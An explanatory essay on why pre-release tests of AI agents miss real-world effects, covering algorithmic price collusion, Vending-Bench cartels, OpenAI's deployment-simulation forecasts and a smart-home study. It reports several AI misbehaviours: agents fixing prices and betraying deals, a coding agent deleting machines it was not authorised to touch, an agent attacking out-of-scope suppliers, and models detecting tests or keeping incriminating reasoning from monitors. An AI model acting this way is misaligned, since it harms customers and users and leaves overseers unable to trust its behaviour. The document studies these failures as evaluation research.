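Many companies already let software set their prices, and some are trying AI agents that buy and negotiate. How well such an agent does, and whether it harms customers, depends on how other buyers and sellers adapt to it. A shop with one competitor across the road is much more exposed to this than a trader on a stock exchange, because the competitor can watch the shop's prices and change its own pricing policy in response. An exchange has thousands of traders, and most of them never learn who moved the price.

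### A price cut that works only in the test

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost 6 each to make. Both charge 10 and sell 50 units a week, so each makes a weekly profit of 200. One seller tests a new pricing agent on past sales, and the agent proposes a price of 9. The rival stayed at 10 in those records, so the test predicts that the seller will sell 80 units and its profit will rise 20% to 240. If the rival matches the cut once the agent is live, each seller sells 55 units and its profit falls 17.5% to 165.

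A short live trial can give the same wrong answer if the rival is slow to react. The seller gains 40 a week until the rival matches the cut and loses 35 a week afterwards. Over four weeks, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than about 13 days to react. A manager who reviews prices once a month may take that long, but software that checks competitors every hour won't.

A test against a frozen rival is also wrong about price rises. The figures above fit a rule in which a seller sells 30 fewer units for each 1 it adds to its own price and 25 more for each 1 the rival adds. If the seller raises its price to 11 and the rival stays at 10, the seller sells only 20 units and earns 100. If the rival also raises its price to 11, each sells 45 units and earns 225. Customers pay for that gain. A pricing agent can therefore lose its owner's money or push prices up as a cartel would, and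 the test can miss both failures.

### Performative prediction and the Lucas critique

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this problem. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model or pricing policy, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss from using θ on a data point z, the performative risk is

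PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the decisions and the data. A replay test changes only the decisions.

A policy θ* is performatively stable if no other policy has a lower average loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* produces. Retraining on those data would return the same policy.

Suppose the agent in the invented market retrains every week and assumes the rival's latest price will not change. The rival matches every price cut, and both set prices in whole numbers.

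| Price both charge | Profit each | Agent's next price | Profit the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 9 | 240 |
| 9 | 165 | 8 | 170 |
| 8 | 120 | 8 | 120 |

The stable price is 8. Each retraining was expected to bring an improvement, but the seller ends up earning 40% less than at the start. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. According to *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), if the data come from rivals who respond as well as they can, a stable policy corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

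The seller can't find the stable price from old data. The stable price is 8 if the rival matches every cut and 9 if it never reacts, but both sellers charged 10 before release, so the sales records would look the same in either case. More weeks of records at a price of 10 won't show how the rival reacts.

Even someone who knows how the data will respond must choose a goal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If μ measures the original bias and ε the strength of the forecast's influence, the best setting on old data is μ, the stable setting is μ/(1 − ε), and the setting with the lowest live risk is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, these settings are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33.

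They also prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. Each round exposes real customers to an unfinished policy, so fewer rounds are better. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that still needs live deployments, but exponentially fewer than an earlier method.

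The economist Robert Lucas made the underlying argument, now called the Lucas critique, about government policy in 1976. Economists were using patterns in past data, such as how unemployment had moved with inflation, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that these patterns depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the patterns used to predict its effects. A company that tests a pricing agent on its rivals' past behaviour makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

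### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The retraining agent in the table drives prices down because it ignores the rival's next move. An agent that learns how its rival responds may find high prices more profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm stores an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge next, given the last prices both sellers charged. It tries prices at random, updates the estimates and gradually experiments less.

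In the main experiment, two such algorithms chose among 15 prices, over and over, until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran this 1,000 times. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

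In the invented market, each seller earns 120 at the competitive price of 8 and 245 if both charge the monopoly price of 13. At the original price of 10, each earns 200, so the profit gain is (200 − 120) ÷ (245 − 120), or 64%.

| Sellers in the simulation | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two | 85% |
| Three | 64% |
| Four | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Less than 60% |
| Two trained algorithms, each newly paired with a stranger | About 20% at first |

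To see what kept prices up, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and both returned to high prices, usually within five to seven periods. This retaliation made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms had no memory, or gave future profit very little weight, they charged close to competitive prices. So the high prices depended on the threat of retaliation, which exists only if the simulated rival can react.

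Language models reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market and instructed each to maximise long-run profit. Each turn, a copy received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The copies could affect each other only through their prices.

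Before pairing the agents, Fish and colleagues tested several models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 did best, finding a nearly optimal price within 100 periods in all three of its runs. These runs tested competence at pricing but couldn't show how GPT-4 would respond to a competitor. When the agents were paired, their prices were above the competitive level.

How high the agents set prices depended on the wording of their instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor would usually increase sales. Both led to high prices in 21 runs of 300 periods each, but the first led to profits close to a monopolist's. The agents' notes suggested that one reason for the high prices was that the agents wanted to avoid price wars. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against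 a price war, the agent set higher prices.

In another test, the two competing agents had different versions of the instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the price and success of the agent with the profit-focused instructions changed with its opponent. It charged less than it had against a copy of itself, and it earned less than its opponent.

The effect can also occur with newer models. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, and average profit was still 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Purchasing agents can show similar behaviour. In repeated auctions, two GPT-4 bidders whose instructions stressed that low bids save money often bid well below the item's value. They kept an average of 11.5% of that value as profit, compared with 0.6% for bidders whose instructions stressed winning.

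Asking the model beforehand doesn't help much. When researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence from a real market. They studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must publish their prices, so a program can detect a competitor's price change almost immediately.

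The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that they looked for sudden changes in four behaviors: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the middle of 2017.

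Stations that adopt pricing software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The study therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since head offices may have helped to pay for the software. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but not at stations without local competitors.

In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if every station had adopted algorithmic pricing. Margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower figures, 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted, so the size of the increase is less certain than the finding that it depended on every station adopting.

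The first station to adopt pricing software could compare its margins before and after and find little difference. That result would be accurate, but it would stop applying once its competitor bought similar software. A simulation result can stop applying in the same way, even if the simulator has no errors, when the other agents in the market change.

### Doubts about collusion outside the laboratory

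The researchers themselves raise several objections. Q-learning is slow, and with typical settings Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods of training, or eight years at five minutes per period. A firm could train its algorithm offline first, but the algorithms lost most of their extra profit when paired with algorithms they had not trained against. But they recovered much of it in less than a tenth of the original training time, so this protects buyers only temporarily.

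The objection about speed is weaker for language models because they need no separate training in the market and reached high prices within 300 periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists this as one reason they are plausible pricing agents for real firms. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

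A more serious objection is that the experiments are simpler than real markets. The sellers mostly run the same kind of algorithm and face stable costs and demand. In a real market, a seller may cut its price because its costs have fallen or it has stock to clear. A rival that mistakes this for an attempt to take its customers may start a price war that neither can easily stop, which would make high prices harder to sustain. Calvano and colleagues tested random demand and still found a profit gain of 70% or more, but they did not test lasting cost changes that only one seller could see.

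High prices also don't prove collusion. An algorithm may have failed to learn the best price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium if sellers respond to each other automatically and some can change prices more often than others. Customers pay the high price either way, but a regulator who finds no collusion may have no legal basis to act.

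In the petrol study, Clark and Ershov report that stations became quicker to match a price cut in markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, which fits a strategy of punishing cuts. But they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any fuel brand or software company, and they say theorists haven't agreed on whether pricing algorithms will collude. This evidence is reason enough for a developer to test for collusion, but it is too weak to predict how often collusion will happen.

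### Markets built for AI agents

Agents in the pricing experiments can do very little except set prices, but AI agents can also search, bargain, make promises and lie. Researchers have built richer simulated markets to see what happens when they do.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulator from Microsoft in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The customer agents search for businesses, ask questions and pay, while the business agents answer and make offers. The customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers know which deal would have been best for each customer and can measure how much value the agents miss.

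In Microsoft's study, customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, even when a better one followed. A shopping test that presents all the offers in one list can't reveal this bias, because no offer arrives first. Once sellers learn of the bias, they may put more effort into answering quickly than into offering a good price, and a test based on their earlier behaviour would then understate the harm to customers.

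The AI testing company Andon Labs runs a simulated vending machine business in two forms, so an agent working alone can be compared with one among competitors. In the single-agent form, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs one machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The score is the average over five runs. In the Arena form, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay each other.

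In an Arena round on 24 July 2026, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the agents knew that their competitors were AI models but not which ones:

| Model | Final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average on the single-agent leaderboard, $11,182, but came second here. One round with a gap of $400 says little about which model is better. (The trade magazine Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the $11,182 in its account of the Arena contest, an easy mistake that makes a result without competitors look like a result against them.)

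The agents' conduct is more informative than their balances. In a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. A single-agent test has no competitors, so it can't reveal a model's tendency to conspire with them or betray them.

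Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier Arena contest. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Attempts at price-fixing therefore recurred with different mixes of models, though the same model did not always start them. Because several models changed at once between contests, it is hard to tell how much any one agent's conduct depended on its opponents.

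In separate business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many messages, so it may have colluded more because it interacted more with the other agents.

A further weakness of these simulations is that the models detected they were in one, as Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports. They may or may not behave better with a real company's money. The results are good evidence that the models can organise a cartel without being told to, but they give little indication of how often this would happen in a real market.

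Collusion doesn't always show up in the price of one product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. They divided the market between them, so a developer who watched them compete over only one product could miss the collusion.

### Choosing the opponents

As in the driving tests, results depend partly on the simulated population, so a claim such as "earned 20% more" is incomplete unless the developer also reports which other agents were included, what information they had and whether they could learn.

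Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain a suspect algorithm and test it in a copy of its market, and Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms before release. But a regulator who pairs a trained algorithm with a stand-in rival might see the profit gain fall from 85% to 20% and conclude that the algorithm is nearly harmless. That conclusion would be wrong if the algorithm went back to its usual rival or had time to adapt to a new one. The test has to include the likely rivals and last long enough for both sides to learn.

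Nobody can test every possible mix of competitors, but a few choices cover quite different risks:

| Simulated opponents | Problem they can expose |
|---|---|
| Rivals that match every price cut | Gains that depend on a passive competitor |
| Copies of the same agent | High prices or shared mistakes once many firms use it |
| Agents from other developers | Good results that depend on a familiar partner |
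| Agents trained to exploit it | Weaknesses that a competitor could find and use |

Developers should report results against each kind of opponent separately. To average them, developers would need to know how common each kind will be, and the release itself may change that. If the agent does well, more firms will buy it and its copies will meet each other more often. Competitors may also retrain their own agents to respond to it.

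A small pilot of pricing software can almost completely miss a rise in margins that occurs only where competing sellers both use the software. Suppose a developer supplies it to 20% of petrol stations, chosen at random, in towns with two stations each. Both stations would have it, and margins would rise, in only 4% of towns (0.2 × 0.2). If the software reached 80% of stations, that share would be 64%. The pilot could give early warning only if the developer deliberately supplied both stations in some towns and compared those towns with the rest.

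## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

A chatbot usually deals with one person at a time, so its developer has fewer reactions to predict than the developer of a pricing agent. The developer may also have records of what many people asked the previous version. OpenAI replays such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and has checked some of its forecasts against live conversations.

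### How the method works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, follow five steps:

1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete whatever came after it.
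2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The team freezes the grading instructions, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the team grades a sample of the new model's live replies in the same way and compares the rates.

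Suppose a user asked the old model to summarise a contract and then complained that the summary left out the penalties. The new model receives the request, the old summary and the complaint, and writes the next reply, which the user never sees.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, eleven of which concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate, self-harm or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to be working in the background.

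The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out corporate accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. It filtered the live traffic in the same way, so a forecast could match the live rate and still be wrong about the excluded conversations. The same grader also scored both the replayed and the live conversations, so comparing the two rates would not reveal errors the grader makes in both. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast can match the measured live rate even though both are half the true figure.

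### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues produced their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they set a stricter test by registering forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the live sample, which was due to start seven days after release, starts on 12 March. Both dates suggest a release on 5 March. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the April forecasts are a fair test of accuracy, although they came too late to inform the release.

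The first comparison is between replay and OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, which use real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the live rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the older tests 7 times.

Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism. Those tests found no extremist content from any of the models, and the team counted each tie as a wrong prediction, which is defensible because a test that finds nothing gives no warning. Without extremism, the replayed conversations were right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7, a difference of two cases.

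OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compares 60 forecast rates with the live ones. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 like a doubling from 100 to 200. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, it would be 15 or about 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, while reusing GPT-5.2's live rates gives about 0.87.

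A direct comparison of the two approaches also showed no overall gain from replay (p = 0.66, where values below 0.05 usually count as evidence of a gain). Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer deciding on a release doesn't yet know which categories' rates will change that much.

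The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. A developer willing to accept up to 10 cases per 100,000 would have approved GPT-5.4 based on the forecast, but the live rate would have been more than three times that limit.

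Replay forecast that rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's live rates by a factor of at least 1.5. The live rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (fabricated facts, calculator hacking and harassment), replay forecast an improvement but the rate rose, which is the worse kind of mistake for a safety decision.

Two errors had also made the method look better at first. After seeing the live results, Williams and colleagues found that they had miscalculated the rates predicted from the older tests. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The corrections raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with unchanged rates and from 0.006 to 0.047 for the one with the older tests. They report both changes and don't treat the 0.047 as confirmation.

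### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team had decided beforehand to count a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would produce about 20 cases on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The result therefore suggests that any new kind occurred less often than 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations.

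This conclusion depends on the team's assumption that the audit recognises every kind of behaviour that appears ten times. The main evidence for the assumption comes from a later audit of a simulated release of GPT-5.1, which found calculator hacking, a behaviour new in that model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

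### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live service or because people's conversations have changed. The team separated these causes by replaying two sets of conversations with GPT-5.4.

Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 live replies, but in only 15 when it is replayed on the same conversations. The model and the conversations are the same, so the test environment must account for this factor of 2. Suppose it misbehaves in 20 when it is replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations. Only the conversations differ between the two replays, so they account for the increase from 15 to 20, a factor of 1.33. This increase partly cancels the error from the test environment, so the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2.

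The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the actual forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed replies with a different software pipeline from the one that serves live users. They have since fixed this mismatch.

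This full comparison needs live conversations with the new model, but a developer can check the environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. The error for the new model could be larger if it uses tools differently.

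Outside auditors have to work with public conversations. To test how accurate their forecasts could be, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would behave better, which is better than chance but much too weak to decide a release on.

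### The user who can't reply

Like recorded drivers and traders, recorded users can't react to a new agent. Deployment simulation partly avoids this problem by generating only one reply, so it stops before the user would answer. But the user's earlier messages were still written in response to the old model. If people confide more in a warmer new model, the old records won't contain those more personal conversations.

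Comparing the two replays gives some idea of how much this matters. Switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's own, which include people's real responses to GPT-5.4, changed the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That figure also includes the effect of changes in what people were asking about. Misbehaviour rates often varied more over the weeks a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but Williams and colleagues think that replaying only the most recent conversations could reduce the error.

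In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. Williams and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether this is because people respond to similar models in much the same way or because the simulated turns were too unrealistic to help. One reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 live replies, about three times the forecast of 10.6. Such behaviour could easily build up over a long conversation, which may explain the gap, but so may the test environment.

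A replay can't show how others would have reacted to the agent. This is probably a smaller problem for chatbot conversations than for markets, because people using a chatbot don't usually compete with it, and one person's conversation rarely affects the next person's.

OpenAI also uses interactive simulation for some risks. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in which simulated users respond to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. Graders check every reply. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. These tests can show that a model responds unsafely under pressure, but they don't measure how often real users will apply that pressure.

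OpenAI's account of the tests includes no comparison between the simulated users and real people, though OpenAI could make one from data it already has. Engineers could take the openings of real conversations with GPT-5.4, have simulated users continue them with the same model, and compare the misbehaviour rate several turns later with the rate in the real conversations. If the rates differ, the simulated users are unlikely to give a reliable forecast for the next model. Even if the rates match, the test would not show how people respond to a model with new abilities.

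### Evaluation awareness

Even a realistic set of questions gives misleading results if the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The third measure was "metagaming", the model's reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

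| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% to 26.8% | 0.84% to 76% |

Conventional tests are often recognizable by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the live conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

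Replay has a clear advantage over the conventional tests in these results, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of style. The first measure also covers only what a detector can recognise when asked directly. A model could recognise a test and still behave as usual, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

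### Coding agents with simulated tools

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts servers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Replaying its work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. While monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found a case in which a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work.

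Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the responses that the tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The model simulating the tools could use:

- the original run, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and responses
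- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. It mistakenly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated tool response can look real and still be wrong. If the agent tries to delete a protected database, "deleted" and "permission denied" may both look plausible, but the real server would have given only one of those answers, and the agent's next step depends on which it receives. The original run is also least useful when the new agent does something the old one didn't. Because the judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, they may share blind spots.

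Comparing misbehaviour rates is a better check. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates were roughly within the margin of error of those in the real runs. That supports using the simulated tools for an agent that works much like GPT-5.4.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has included forecasts from replays in its later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It has checked few of these forecasts against live use. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI forecast slightly more misbehaviour in coding than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. OpenAI later changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT with the live rates.

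In July, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more prohibited sexual content, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and 40% fewer harmful mental health responses. OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI used a lenient threshold of p = 0.1 for each comparison and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. In 20 categories with no real change, that threshold would flag about two by chance.

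OpenAI also forecast that, when coding, Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. Severe actions are those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real coding tasks, it found increases of similar size. This match is the best support so far for forecasts made with simulated tools, although some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an earlier version of Sol.

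OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more favourable forecast for Astra. OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 staff coding tasks with Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe actions and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

Evaluation awareness makes that gap harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so their figure isn't directly comparable. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's test, in which the judge took Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra also still had about 57% fewer severe flags after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned a test.

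That adjustment can't remove a model's awareness if the model doesn't write it down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor relies on this reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because it missed more. It would probably still detect many severe actions, such as large deletions, from the actions themselves.

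### New abilities and rare catastrophes

Williams and colleagues warn that their results for a series of similar models aren't evidence about a model with substantially new abilities. People would bring such a model tasks that no recorded conversation contains, and these fall in the share of use that replayed conversations don't cover.

Replay can also miss rare failures even when the replayed conversations are perfectly representative. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations a day.

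Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling, as testers of collision avoidance do with dangerous encounters. This would help only if something in the old conversations can trigger the failure.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute show how much Astra's behavior can depend on the situation. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated all the tools, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked software suppliers outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500.

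Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. The 12% rate also applies only to a situation designed to provoke such attacks, so it isn't a forecast for ordinary use. But in OpenAI's replay of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, the monitor never assigned its highest severity level, reserved for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI therefore treats replay as an addition to adversarial testing, which can put a model in dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create.

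## A household agent checked against physical measurements

OpenAI can compare its forecasts with live conversations only after it releases a model. Testers of a household agent can compare simulated results with real ones before release, because switching a real lamp on and off hundreds of times is easy and harmless. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a home with smart lamps, door sensors and a camera. The team, mostly from Imperial College London, wanted to know how often an action that passes in simulation fails in the home.

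### The false clearance rate

Zhan and colleagues measure this with a conditional probability:

false clearance rate = P(failure in the real home | pass in simulation)

Suppose an agent is tested on 100 scenarios in a simulator and passes 80. If it then fails 8 of those 80 in the home, the false clearance rate is 10%. The 20 scenarios it failed in simulation don't affect this rate, even if it would have passed 15 of them in the home. The rate could therefore be low just because the agent passed almost nothing in simulation, so testers also need to report how many scenarios it passed there.

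The measurement requires running each scenario in both the simulator and the home. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulator that Zhan and colleagues used. It models how devices change a room's temperature, light, humidity and air quality, and it usually scores an agent's control of devices by comparing the devices' final state with the goal. Seo and colleagues suggested that agents could try actions in the simulator before carrying them out in a real home.

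In the real home, the team checked the camera before using its measurements as evidence. They filmed each lamp on and off and compared the brightness. The difference had to be at least 20 times the usual variation between frames, and the midpoint then became the fixed threshold between on and off. If the camera failed this check, the camera-based test gave no result, so a missing measurement couldn't count as agreement. Poor light at dusk ruled out one early session, and midday light ruled out another.

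### Four meanings of success

SimuHome passed all 240 of the main lamp trials on each of four properties. The home gave four different results:

| Property | What has to be true | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The change has happened by the time the command reports that it is done | 240 of 240 |
| Reported state | The home's software shows the new state at the moment of checking | 20 of 240 (8.3%) |
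| Observable effect | The camera sees the new state at the moment of checking | 42 of 240 (17.5%) |
| Settled outcome | The lamp ends up in the right state | 0 of 240 |

A single success rate could have been 0%, 82.5%, 91.7% or 100%, depending on which property the team chose to report. The lamps always ended up in the right state, but some were still visibly lit when the simulator already counted them as off. These failures all occurred when a lamp was checked within about a quarter of a second of an "off" command, probably because the lamps dimmed gradually.

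Such a short delay can matter to an agent that acts on what it reads, even though it doesn't matter to someone leaving the room. Suppose an agent toggles a lamp to turn it off, checks it a tenth of a second later, finds it still lit and toggles it again, which leaves the lamp on. None of the 240 trials could go wrong this way because they followed a fixed list of commands.

The software's record of some devices stayed out of date for much longer. When somebody switched on a television without using the home's software, the software still showed it as off at least 160 seconds later in the two cases the team could time properly. An agent asked to turn off everything in the house might skip that television.

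No settled failures occurred in 240 trials, so by the 3/n rule their rate is below about 1.25%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to two lamps in one home, under the conditions tested. A claim about homes in general would require a sample of homes. Finding no failure in one home shows only that fewer than 95% of homes have this problem, at the same confidence level.

The 17.5% isn't a general rate either, because it depends on when the team checked. If they had checked only after several seconds, the same lamps would probably have had no observable failures.

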